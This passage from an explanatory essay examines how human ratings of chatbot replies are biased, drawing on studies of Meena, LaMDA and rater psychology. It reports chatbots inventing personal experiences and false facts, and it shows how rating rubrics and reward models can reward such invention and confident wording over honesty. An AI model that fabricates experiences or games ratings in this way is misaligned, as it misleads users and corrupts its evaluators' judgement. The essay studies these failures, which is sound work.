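| Order effect | The score depends on what came earlier | An average reply gets a 4 because the last three were terrible |

Leniency is hard to establish from scores alone. Researchers often look for it by comparing the average score with the midpoint of the scale. Saal and colleagues point out that this assumes average performance belongs at the midpoint, even though employers try hard to hire people who are better than that. Similarly, the high share of LaMDA's replies that raters called sensible could mean that the raters were lenient or that LaMDA usually made sense. Deciding between the two requires knowing the true quality of the replies, which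 the ratings were supposed to measure.

Central tendency is also easy to confuse with a narrow range of scores. A rater who gives everything a 4 or 5 uses a narrow range without avoiding the extremes, and these scores are just as poor at separating good replies from better ones.

Side-by-side comparisons depend less on each rater's own standard than separate scores do, and raters can agree closely on them. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), two researchers compared 400 pairs of conversations and agreed well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Both had experience training dialogue systems and followed the same instructions, so crowdworkers might agree less. Comparisons also correct for how harshly someone rates but not for their tastes, so a rater who likes anecdotes will still prefer conversations that include them.

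Order effects can come from the rating form as well as from earlier replies. Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 finding that ratings of two traits correlated more strongly the closer together the traits appeared on the page. The same could happen with SSA's two adjacent questions.

Santhanam and colleagues tested anchoring. Each worker scored 50 sets of replies from three chatbots and could choose any number. About half also saw a human reply to the same message, with its score given as 100. Seeing this reply and its score raised the average score from 58.92 to 72.94 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61.25 to 69.02 when they were on separate screens.

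The anchor also raised agreement in three of the four comparisons. For coherence on its own screen, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.73. It fell only for readability on its own screen, from 0.87 to 0.84. The anchor had also pushed all the ratings in the same direction, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that the ratings improved.

Some of the improvement may have been real. On an open-ended scale, an example scored at 100 gives raters a reference point, and the study couldn't separate the effect of that number from the effect of the human reply shown with it. But the chatbots' scores went up, whereas comparison with a good human reply should, if anything, have lowered them.

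### How much of a rating is the rater?

The best measurements of rater effects come from the workplace. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one sample and 2,142 in another. Each manager received scores on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. With several raters per manager and several scores from each, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation came from the manager's performance and how much from the habits of individual raters.

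The raters' habits accounted for more than half of the variation in both samples, and the managers' performance for about a quarter or less. In *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010) analysed two large sets of similar ratings with a different statistical model. They also found that the individual rater mattered most, but they attributed much more of the variation to the rater's position in the company than the first study did.

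| Source of variation in ratings | Scullen, first sample | Scullen, second sample | Hoffman, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rater | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| Performance of the person rated | 21% | 25% | about 10% |
| Rater's position (boss, peer or subordinate) | small | small | 22% |
| Random error and other remainder | 11% | 18% | about 15% |

Hoffman and colleagues note that psychologists disagree about whether the rater's share of a rating, shown in the first row, is error. Some treat it as bias, while others think raters form different impressions because each knows a different part of the manager's work. For example, a subordinate may see impatience that the boss never sees.

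That defence is weaker when raters all read the same chatbot transcript, though they can still value different things in it, and stronger when each person had their own conversation. The percentages don't carry over to chatbots because they depend on how much the things being rated differ. Quality would account for a much larger share in a test set that mixed good replies with gibberish.

### What averaging removes

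Developers usually deal with individual differences by collecting several ratings and combining them. A simple equation shows how far this can work. Write the score that rater *r* gives reply *i* as

score = qᵢ + sᵣ + bᵢ + eᵣᵢ

Here *q* is the reply's quality, *s* is the rater's severity (negative for a harsh rater), *b* is the raters' shared bias for or against the reply, and *e* is noise. Averaging over *k* independent raters divides the variance of the noise by *k* but doesn't reduce the shared bias. Severity averages out as the noise does if each reply gets different raters. If the same people rate every reply, their severity shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking.

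As an example, suppose that a plain reply is really 0.3 points better than an anecdote, but raters share a bias of 0.5 points in favour of anecdotes. The same raters score both replies, and the noise in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. These are the chances that the worse reply, the anecdote, gets the higher average:

| Raters | No shared bias | Shared bias of 0.5 points |
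|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% |
| 5 | 32% | 62% |
| 25 | 14% | 76% |
| 100 | 2% | 92% |

Without the bias, adding raters makes the right answer more likely. With it, adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely.

Differences in raters' severity don't always average out either. Nyberg, Manuvinakurike and Paetzel-Prüsmann (2021) collected five ratings for each line of dialogue and used averages of such ratings to train a model in *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation*. In their final evaluation, 258 workers did an average of four tasks each, with a standard deviation of ten, so a few people must have done a large part of the work. If those few are harsh, the lines they rate will look worse than the rest.

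*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch models, a family of models from educational testing, to AI systems that act as raters. Its equation has separate terms for the text, the question, the rater's severity, the step on the scale, and any unusual treatment of a particular question by a particular rater. Such models can correct for differences between raters, but they can't detect a bias that every rater shares, because ratings alone can't distinguish it from the quality of the text.

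Meena's raters give a sense of how noisy chatbot ratings are. In each fixed-prompt test, five crowdworkers labelled every reply. Adiwardana and colleagues report that they agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Some of this agreement is luck, since even people who answer at random will often match. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

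Alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. It was fairly low, at 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues considered the agreement reasonable because the questions are subjective and the final results combine many labels.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much combining ratings helps. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

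k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha is only a rough estimate of one rater's reliability, but using it in the formula gives a reliability for five raters of about 0.78 for sensibleness and 0.68 for specificity. Specificity would need eight or nine raters per reply to reach 0.78. These figures are respectable and support combining labels.

But the formula counts everything the raters agree on as signal. If a fifth of their agreement comes from a shared liking for anecdotes, then a fifth of the 0.78 reflects that liking too. A reward model trained on the labels would also learn it.

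In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tried four rating formats with 40 workers each. People who had never rated chatbot replies before agreed with each other more than people who had. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest that experienced raters bring preconceived ideas to the task. However, the inexperienced group was larger in all four formats. If the reported figures describe the reliability of a group's average, the larger group would score higher even if its members agreed no more closely with each other.

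### Ratings that replicate

Paid crowdworkers can produce very repeatable ratings if researchers screen them well, as Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) showed in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. The ConvAI2 organisers, however, had to throw out their volunteers' scores.

Each worker talked to six chatbots in random order and rated each conversation right after it ended. Five were ordinary research systems. The sixth was deliberately broken and gave random replies with some words swapped for unrelated ones. Workers marked, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with seven statements about whether the chatbot was interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive, on topic, and obviously a chatbot.

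Ji and colleagues excluded any worker who didn't rate the broken chatbot significantly below the others. This catches people who click at random and people who give everything high marks. The second group would pass a test that only checked whether they rated a good conversation highly. The researchers then subtracted each remaining worker's average from their scores and divided by that worker's standard deviation, so a harsh worker and a lenient one with the same preferences end up with the same scores.

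Two runs of the study each used about 250 workers. In the first, 69.5% of workers passed the screening check, and in the second, 56.0% did. The two runs gave ten chatbots almost the same overall scores, with a correlation of 0.969. Among the individual qualities rated, the correlation was 0.952 for interestingness and lowest, at 0.646, for whether it was obvious that the user was talking to a chatbot. Agreement was close to random among workers who failed the check, so much of the noise in unscreened ratings probably comes from people who aren't really doing the task.

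This is convincing evidence that the ratings are not just noise, at least for chatbots that differ clearly. The evidence is less complete for chatbots that are closely matched. The researchers tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference, and the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% of pairs.

A high correlation between runs doesn't show that the ratings measure conversational quality. Both runs used the same questions, the same chatbots and workers from the same platform. If those workers liked invented anecdotes, they would have liked them both times. Screening and standardising deal with *e* and *s* in the rating equation but leave *q* and *b* combined. The broken chatbot doesn't separate them either, because a worker can spot nonsense and still be charmed by a well-told falsehood.

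### Disagreement that isn't noise

The choice of whose ratings to discard can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two collections of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so a larger sample of the same raters would not have cancelled it out. These were judgements about harm, and the effect on ratings of conversation could be smaller or larger.

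Raters who are each consistent can still disagree with one another for good reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who rated chatbot replies about mental health disagreed because they followed different clinical philosophies. An average of their scores may not represent any of those philosophies. The study also cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which raters' demographics predicted their disagreements.

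In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), age, gender and education did not significantly predict how people rated chatbots' answers, but experience of therapy did. People with less than a year of therapy tended to give lower ratings, but for Gemini's answers an opposite effect roughly cancelled this out.

The simple rating equation treats such differences between raters as noise, and averaging the ratings produces a single taste that may suit only the majority. Suppose 60% of raters like a follow-up question at the end of every reply and 40% dislike it just as strongly. The average is slightly positive, so a chatbot trained on it will ask everyone follow-up questions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of raters, the treatment of disagreement and the rating scale can all change how a trained model behaves.

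A rater's labels can also drift over time, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists fatigue among the things that affect human judgements and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Fatigue seems likely in Santhanam and colleagues' study, where scoring took 57 minutes on average. Their slower workers mostly agreed less with each other than the faster ones did, but that could reflect tiredness, distraction or more careful thought. Some of the groups also had only four or five people.

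A newer concern is that raters may ask a chatbot how to score a conversation. *Rating the Raters* found significant differences between AI and human ratings, so copied ratings would not be equivalent to human ones. Copying would also be hard to detect from agreement figures, because raters who consulted the same model would share its mistakes and agree more often.

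## Specificity and invented detail

Raters who follow Google's instructions give "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" the point for specificity, although a chatbot has never watched a tennis match. *LaMDA* gives a second example, in which a user says "I love Eurovision". The reply "Me too" is not specific, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is. Both replies falsely claim to love the contest, and the second earns the point because it adds detail. Talking about oneself is an easy way to supply that detail.

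People take many of the details they mention in conversation from their own lives. A chatbot can use what the user has said and what it learned about the world in training, but if it imitates people closely, it will also describe a life it hasn't had. Adiwardana and colleagues give an example in which the other speaker names Fiji as a favourite island. Meena answers, "Fiji, yes! I've been there once", and calls it the most beautiful place it has ever been. Raters labelled the reply sensible and specific. In a longer version of the conversation, the other speaker asks what is nice about Fiji, and Meena says "Just a beautiful place". Raters didn't label that reply specific, although it is much more honest.

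A rater can look up a false claim about Fiji, but no reference work covers a holiday the chatbot made up for itself.

### More detail, more chances to be wrong

Google trained Meena on social media conversations, without any ratings, so the biographical details it invented came from imitation. Adiwardana and colleagues list ten of Meena's replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" In one, the speaker moved to Hawaii a year ago and is going to college for marine biology. In others, the speaker comes from the Pacific Northwest, was born in the desert, or lives in California and goes to the ocean almost every weekend. Another reply is just "It's pretty and soothing." The replies vary enough in invented biography for ratings to select for it. A rater looking for specificity would probably prefer the reply about studying marine biology to the one that only calls the ocean pretty and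 soothing.

Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words, affects both detail and accuracy. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that a high temperature favours rare words that suit the context, such as relevant names, but can make wrong ones too likely. A low temperature favours common words, which are safer but less specific. They also suspected that DialoGPT's replies were short and generic because its developers had optimised it for a kind of Turing test, in which a chatty reply is more likely to contain a mistake.

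If each detail in a reply has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a reply with three details has a 73% chance of being entirely right, and a reply with five has a 59% chance.

### False facts

LaMDA's developers give an example of a plausible but false detail. One of them asked the model what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. Its first draft praised how her work had changed over her life and said she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The claim is specific and probably interesting, and only a rater who knew the dates or looked them up would mark it as not sensible.

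The team meant its groundedness measure to catch such errors:

groundedness = replies whose claims about the outside world have support in authoritative sources / all replies that make such claims

A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no claim about the outside world, so it doesn't affect the score. A chatbot could therefore do well by making very few claims, much as GenericBot did well on sensibleness by saying nothing specific. The team also reported "informativeness", the same supported replies as a share of all replies, which empty replies lower.

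Crowdworkers supplied the training examples by searching for evidence and rewriting LaMDA's replies to match it. LaMDA learned from these examples to write search queries, read the results and revise its draft before answering. In the Gascoigne conversation, it searched for the two artists' names and found nothing to support the claim about Miró. In its final answer, it replaced that claim with the statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The new claim is just as specific, and a museum's website supports it.

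After all this training, 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world were attributable to a known source. Crowdworkers with access to search did considerably better. The team acknowledged that a claim can have a source and still be false. In another published conversation, LaMDA correctly said that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the Moon, then told the user that he had brought back samples of Moon rock.

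### A made-up life

Groundedness doesn't penalize the holiday in Fiji, because it exempts an "improvised persona". The instructions treat claims about the speaker as impossible to verify objectively, but anyone who knows that the speaker is a chatbot knows, without searching, that it has never been to Fiji. Treating such claims as unverifiable would be reasonable if the speaker were a person, since a stranger's holidays are hard to check.

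Some replies in *LaMDA* give detailed accounts of things that never happened. When asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, the fine-tuned model gave a story from first grade about telling a girl that her hair looked like a Brillo pad. The reply added that it still thought about this all the time and ended with "Im sorry, Heather." When asked how long pickling takes, the pretrained model gave a general answer of three or four days, while the fine-tuned model described its own habits ("I usually do them for a couple of hours") and added a link to a recipe site. A user might reasonably take the link as support for the whole reply, including the pickling experience.

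Other examples show the opposite. Asked about lizards, the pretrained model claimed to have kept two bearded dragons for years, while the fine-tuned one gave a fact about eyelids with a link. These examples can't show whether fine-tuning made invented experiences more or less common overall, because the developers selected all of them.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such claims are in chatbot replies and in conversational training data. They took 880 two-line dialogues from nine sources and asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully say the second line. Some workers pictured a friendly humanoid robot and others a chatbot from 2027. The researchers discarded more than half of the completed surveys for signs of carelessness, which left 286 people. The table shows how many replies the majority judged that a machine could not truthfully give.

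| Source of the replies | Impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| PersonaChat, descriptions of characters to play | about half |
| Blender, a Facebook chatbot from 2020 | about a third |
| Multi-Session Chat, crowdworkers playing characters | about 30% |
| Reddit | about 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, chat based on articles | about 14% |
| Empathetic Dialogues and Persuasion for Good | about 10% each |
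| MultiWOZ, restaurant bookings and similar tasks | almost none |

(The ninth source, replies from Blender's successor to users who mostly asked whether it was a robot, came out close to Blender itself.)

PersonaChat supplied the characters for the ConvAI2 contest, so a system that played its character well often had to claim things that could not be true of it. Blender was trained on a mixture of data much like the Reddit, character-based, Wikipedia and empathetic conversations in the table. Its share of impossible replies is at the upper end of the range for those sources, although with about 100 replies per source, each figure could easily be off by eight percentage points.

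Telling a model that it is an AI may help. When Gros and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that described it as an AI assistant, about 17% of its replies were impossible for a machine, even though the researchers had chosen conversations that tended to produce such replies. The estimate is rough, with a range of 8% to 25%. The researchers found no difference between small and very large models. The ratings are also noisy. The researchers examined 215 written explanations, and 80 gave no clear reason for the score.

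These workers were judging whether a claim was possible, not whether they would enjoy hearing it. Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize, offers a hint about whether people enjoy such claims. Its developers wrote more than 1,000 answers to possible questions about its life and tastes. In a sample conversation, it says it recently watched *Crazy Rich Asians*, and that the music stood out when it watched *A Star Is Born*.

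In *Gunrock*, Yu, Cohn and colleagues (2019) analysed 34,432 user conversations, which had an average rating of 3.65 stars out of 5. Among users who asked the chatbot at least one question about its backstory, those who asked twice as many questions gave ratings about 7% higher, or roughly a quarter of a star, according to the fitted model. This is only a correlation. People who already like a chatbot will probably ask it more about itself, and a longer conversation leaves more time for questions.

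Some of the backstory could be true of a machine. When asked about the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Gunrock claims a taste that suits a computer. It says it especially liked the episodes with IBM's computer Watson because it is impressed by what a supercomputer can do.

Gunrock could also take its details from the user. If someone mentioned having a pet, it asked about the animal and used its name in remarks such as "Oliver is a great name for a cat!" Users who said they had a pet rated their conversations 0.15 stars higher than those who said they didn't, though Yu and colleagues point out that pet owners may be friendlier to chatbots. The remark about Oliver is as specific as the one about *A Star Is Born*, and Gunrock didn't have to invent anything to make it.

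### Why detail persuades

The specificity criterion requires raters to reward detail. Detail may also influence their other judgements, such as whether a reply makes sense or which of two replies is better, by making a false claim more believable.

The psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus studied this effect in the late 1980s with mock jurors, who read court cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case, the amount of detail in each side's testimony influenced how credible the jurors found the witnesses and how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, the detail in the prosecution witness's testimony influenced their judgements of guilt. Some jurors reasoned that a witness who remembered more trivial details must also remember the culprit better. Bell and Loftus published further work on "trivial persuasion" in 1989.

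The effect doesn't always appear. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four studies by Bell and Jones (1994) in which minor details had no statistically significant effect on judgements of honesty. Detail may make a witness's memory seem better without making the witness seem more honest. The same article describes a 1981 finding by Wells and Leippe that jurors can be wrong to treat memory for detail as a sign of accurate identification. People who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately, possibly because they had been looking at the culprit's face.

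The jurors' reasoning is even less reliable when applied to a chatbot. A witness who remembers the colour of the getaway car was probably at least at the scene, but a language model can produce the same detail even if the car never existed.

The witness's confidence matters too. Lewandowsky's *The dark side of easy questions* describes an experiment by Michael and Garry that changed only the order in which witnesses answered questions. Jurors trusted a witness's accuracy more if the witness had started out very confident.

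### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors from chatbot raters. They had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some replies authoritative and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality and a third scored assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 replies themselves for each type of error.

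Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive replies. They thought cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers suggest that cautious replies had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Raters' general impression of a reply also affected their judgement of facts. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a reply that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as more likely to contain factual errors and to contradict itself, although neither depends on the prompt. This looks like the halo effect, applied to facts rather than to a matter of taste like the lecturer's accent in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

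Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. That doesn't show that sounding confident raises ratings, because good replies may just tend to sound more assertive. Cohere's Command 52B was less assertive than other models of the same quality, so a chatbot can apparently score well without sounding as confident.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in the comparisons used to train an open-source reward model. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters preferred plain statements, disliked doubt, and didn't particularly like phrases such as "I'm 100% certain".

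Raters who rejected uncertain replies may have had good reasons. When Zhou and colleagues asked chatbots multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right only 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If the same was true of the texts the raters compared, the uncertain replies they rejected were often wrong.

The reward model trained on these comparisons favored plain over uncertain wording much more strongly than the raters did. Its average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain wording means that raters should choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, far more often than they did. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers scored openings such as "I think it's"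 without an answer after them. But the result would fit the pattern described earlier, in which a slight preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model.

People also place a great deal of trust in plain statements. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the beginning of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. Chatbots usually state invented details plainly, so a reader has no more reason to doubt an invented "I've been there once" than a true statement.

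These experiments used models from 2023, so their error rates are out of date. The raters' habits may have changed less, although voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please. Tone was still a concern in 2025, when Moonshot warned that its rubric might favour confident replies from Kimi K2.

### When the check on facts works

Google's rubrics guard against false detail by giving no points to a reply that raters recognise as factually wrong. The specificity criterion also solved the problem of empty answers like GenericBot's.

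How well the safeguard works depends on how often raters notice invented details. If a chatbot has no true detail to offer, it can give a vague reply, which we assume raters will always find sensible, or invent something specific. Under SSA, the vague reply scores 50%, while the invented one scores 100% if raters don't notice the invention and 0% if they do. The invented reply therefore scores higher on average whenever the chance of raters noticing is below 50%. The table also gives the threshold for SSI and for the formula LaMDA used to choose replies, which gave sensibleness triple weight.

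| Score | Invention wins if detection is below | Same, if the invention is also interesting |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 50% |
| SSI | 50% | 67% |
| LaMDA's ranking formula | 25% | 40% |

The triple weight makes invented detail improve a chatbot's score less often, which is an argument for using that weight. Adding interestingness to SSA makes invention improve the score more often if the invented detail is interesting. In every case, a true reply that is equally specific and interesting scores at least as well as an invented one, so the problem is greatest when the chatbot has nothing true and specific to say.

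LaMDA's majority rule makes detection less likely, since three of the five raters have to notice an error. Suppose each has a 30% chance of noticing, independently of the others, and says yes otherwise. The chance that at least one notices is 83%, but the chance that three or more do is only 16%. At 16%, inventing details is the better strategy under every score in the table. Majority voting is a sensible way to deal with careless raters, but it also overrules a single rater who knows when Miró was working.

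Quality raters were told to use common sense and to say no when in doubt, which helps them catch claims that sound doubtful but not false ones that sound ordinary. The groundedness raters had to check every factual claim with a search tool. The fixed prompts for Meena and LaMDA were also mostly social, so they invited few factual claims. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that they left out questions such as how fast a cheetah is.

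Raters don't need a search tool to recognize that a chatbot has invented details about its own life, but they do need to know that the speaker is a chatbot. LaMDA's instructions to raters omitted this. Gros and colleagues recommend asking whether a reply is good "for an AI chatbot", not just whether it is good.

Even that may not be enough, because people can notice an impossible claim without minding it. In one of Meena's live conversations, the user asked where it had heard a joke, and Meena said in the food court at the mall. The user replied, "wow, i didn't know you could walk!" and a little later complimented Meena on its sense of humour.

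## Interestingness and showmanship

SSA does not measure whether a reply is fun to read, so Meena got no credit for its humour. LaMDA's developers added the interestingness criterion to get more satisfying answers, such as practical advice on how to throw a ball, rather than to reward humour. But under the instructions in *LaMDA*, a reply earns the same point whether it is insightful, surprising or witty.

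"Away from the greenhouse" is also a sensible, specific and mildly witty answer to "How do I throw a ball?", and a rater could mark it interesting. The label doesn't record why the rater found an answer interesting, so training on it rewards the joke and the advice equally.

Raters are also instructed to mark "monotonous and predictable" replies as not interesting, but correct answers are often predictable. For example, "Paris" is the correct answer to a question about the capital of France, but it won't arouse curiosity.

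LaMDA's developers did try to avoid one kind of showmanship. They wrote that they wanted its replies to be interesting, separately from how well it drew users into further conversation.

### Where LaMDA's gains came from

Raters found 25.7% of the finished model's replies interesting, up from 15.8% before fine-tuning. Size mattered less than fine-tuning. The smallest version of LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, scored 23.4% after fine-tuning, well above the 137-billion-parameter version without it. Raters could only call a reply interesting if they had already called it specific, so the last column of the table shows the share of specific replies that they also found interesting.

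| Version of LaMDA | Specific | Interesting | Interesting, as a share of specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, pretrained | 46.5% | 10.8% | 23% |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 23.4% | 31% |
| 137 billion, pretrained | 49.8% | 15.8% | 32% |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 79.0% | 25.7% | 33% |

In the large model, the share of specific replies that were also interesting hardly changed. Had it stayed the same, the rise in specificity alone would have raised interestingness to about 25%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from more replies reaching the third question, without the model becoming wittier or more insightful. In the small model, specificity accounts for only about half of the gain.

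The fine-tuned LaMDA model was also rated more interesting than the crowdworkers who wrote replies for comparison, though the developers considered these workers a weak baseline. They had told the workers to be interesting and let them use search tools, but had given them little training. Being more interesting than people doing a routine paid task is a much weaker result than being more interesting than a good conversationalist.

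One published conversation illustrates LaMDA's livelier manner. LaMDA was playing Mount Everest and used so many exclamation marks that the user asked why. It replied that it was "extremely excited when people visit me". The developers chose both the role and the transcript, so this example doesn't show that the ratings caused the enthusiasm.

### Rare words and frequent questions

See and colleagues tested much more directly which habits make a chatbot seem interesting. They varied one chatbot's style in controlled ways and had more than 100 crowdworkers rate each of 28 versions. Each worker chatted for six turns, with both sides playing assigned characters, and then answered questions about eight qualities, including interestingness, engagingness, fluency and making sense.

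To make the chatbot more specific, the researchers made it use rarer words. They measured the rarity of a word *w* by

log(R / c_w)

where *R* is the number of replies in the training data and *c_w* is the number that contain the word. They then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. In one method, weighted decoding, the program adds a bonus for rarity to each possible next word. In the other, conditional training, the model learns from replies that the researchers had sorted into ten levels of rarity, and they can then ask it for a particular level.

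When the user says "I'm studying law at the moment", the version with no bonus answers "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a bonus weight of 3, it also asks how long the user has been studying. With a weight of 7, it says "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". With a weight of 10, it produces gibberish in several languages.

Every version in the table below was prevented from repeating itself, and the baseline had no other control. In a separate test, workers read a conversation with the baseline next to one with a more specific version and chose the more interesting speaker. Each comparison used about 300 judgements.

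| Version | Average word rarity | Chosen over baseline as more interesting | Interestingness (1–4) | Making sense (1–4) | Fluency (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.18 | – | 2.96 | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| Conditional training, level 7 | 0.22 | 56.2% | 2.90 | 3.59 | 3.64 |
| Weighted decoding, weight 4 | 0.21 | 75.5% | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Weighted decoding, weight 6 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 3.06 | 3.50 | 3.52 |

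The version with a weight of 6 won most often, although it used rarer words than people, who averaged 0.21, and made less sense than the baseline. But at a weight of 8, scores fell to 2.55 for interestingness and 2.91 for making sense.

Workers most often said they chose a more specific version because it offered more information. For the version with a weight of 4, the next most common reasons were "They describe their life in more detail" and "Funny". The model was playing an assigned character, so it either took the details of that life from the script or made them up. Raters who call this interesting reward the same habit that produced Meena's story about a trip to Fiji.

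The chatbot's interestingness rating also rose when the researchers stopped it from repeating itself. The average increased by 0.61 points from 2.35, about six times the gain from the most successful use of rare words.

### A landslide in pairs, a tie on the scale

The rating scale showed almost none of the difference that the paired comparisons did. The average scores for the baseline and the version with a weight of 6 differ by only 0.10 points, while the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen score for the more specific version would beat one for the baseline only about 53% of the time, but in the paired comparisons that version won 84.1% of the time.

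See and colleagues offer two explanations. Interestingness is especially subjective, so it's hard to make different workers' scores comparable. The workers may also have been rating the task, which had two strangers swap facts about made-up characters and so limited how interesting the conversation could be. The wording supports the second explanation. On the scale, workers rated how interesting or boring they found "this conversation", while in the comparison they chose the more interesting speaker and were told to ignore the other person's side. Even conversations between two humans scored only 3.23 on the scale.

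A forced choice can also turn a small difference that most people notice into a large majority. This affects training because reward models usually learn from choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 84.1% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.7, so optimisation would push the chatbot strongly towards rare words. A developer who looked only at the scale ratings might conclude that rare words made no difference.

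### Asking instead of telling

A chatbot can also be lively without inventing anything, by asking questions. In the study, workers found the chatbot most engaging when 65.7% of its turns contained a question, compared with 28.8% in the human conversations. The version they considered the best listener asked questions less often, in 48.9% of its turns.

The peak was not very high. Versions that asked questions in anywhere from 2% to 99.5% of their turns all had unadjusted engagingness scores between 2.84 and 3.07. Humans scored 3.31 with far fewer questions, so asking questions was at best a partial substitute for whatever made people engaging.

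When the chatbot asked a question in nearly every turn, only 11.9% of workers said it asked too many. Yet the organisers of the ConvAI2 contest suspected that Hugging Face's chatbot missed first place because it asked questions constantly. Both could be true, because people may enjoy a conversation less without blaming the questions. See and colleagues also caution that they instructed people to get to know each other, and that users might be less patient in ordinary conversation.

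### The Doctor Fox lecture

Educational researchers studied entertaining but empty talk long before chatbots. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education. They presented him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to combine jokes and a warm manner with double talk, invented words and contradictions. According to *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977), three audiences heard the lecture, all gave more favourable than unfavourable answers, and nobody recognised it as nonsense. Over 90% said it had stimulated their thinking, but Walker points out that the researchers didn't ask whether they had understood it.

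The experiment had no serious lecture for comparison and no test of what people had learned. Ware and Williams added both in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). They filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The lecture covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and he delivered each of these once with enthusiasm, humour and friendliness and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question test.

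| Delivery | Teaching points | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, ratings didn't differ significantly with the amount of content, although test scores fell as content was removed. When it was flat, students rated the fullest lecture well above the one with 14 points. A lively style seems to have made the ratings less sensitive to content. Knight reports that a 1976 experiment again found that ratings of highly expressive lectures didn't reflect how much they covered or how much students learned.

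But the lively lectures also led to better test scores. Students who heard four points delivered with enthusiasm did as well as those who heard 26 delivered flatly. Ware and Williams couldn't tell whether the students had learned more or tried harder on the test. Either way, a rating that rewards liveliness measures more than entertainment.

A later replication changed the interpretation of the original lecture. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students and again got favourable ratings. They tested whether the ratings came from a tendency to agree with questionnaire items, the unfamiliar subject, or the speaker's apparent prestige, but the effect persisted in every group. The students enjoyed the lecture but, when asked directly, said they didn't think they had learned anything from it.

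That is somewhat encouraging for designers of chatbot rubrics, because people charmed by a performance may still answer sensibly when asked what they got out of it. Raters are not asked this when they score LaMDA's responses for interestingness, or when they vote for the better of two answers.

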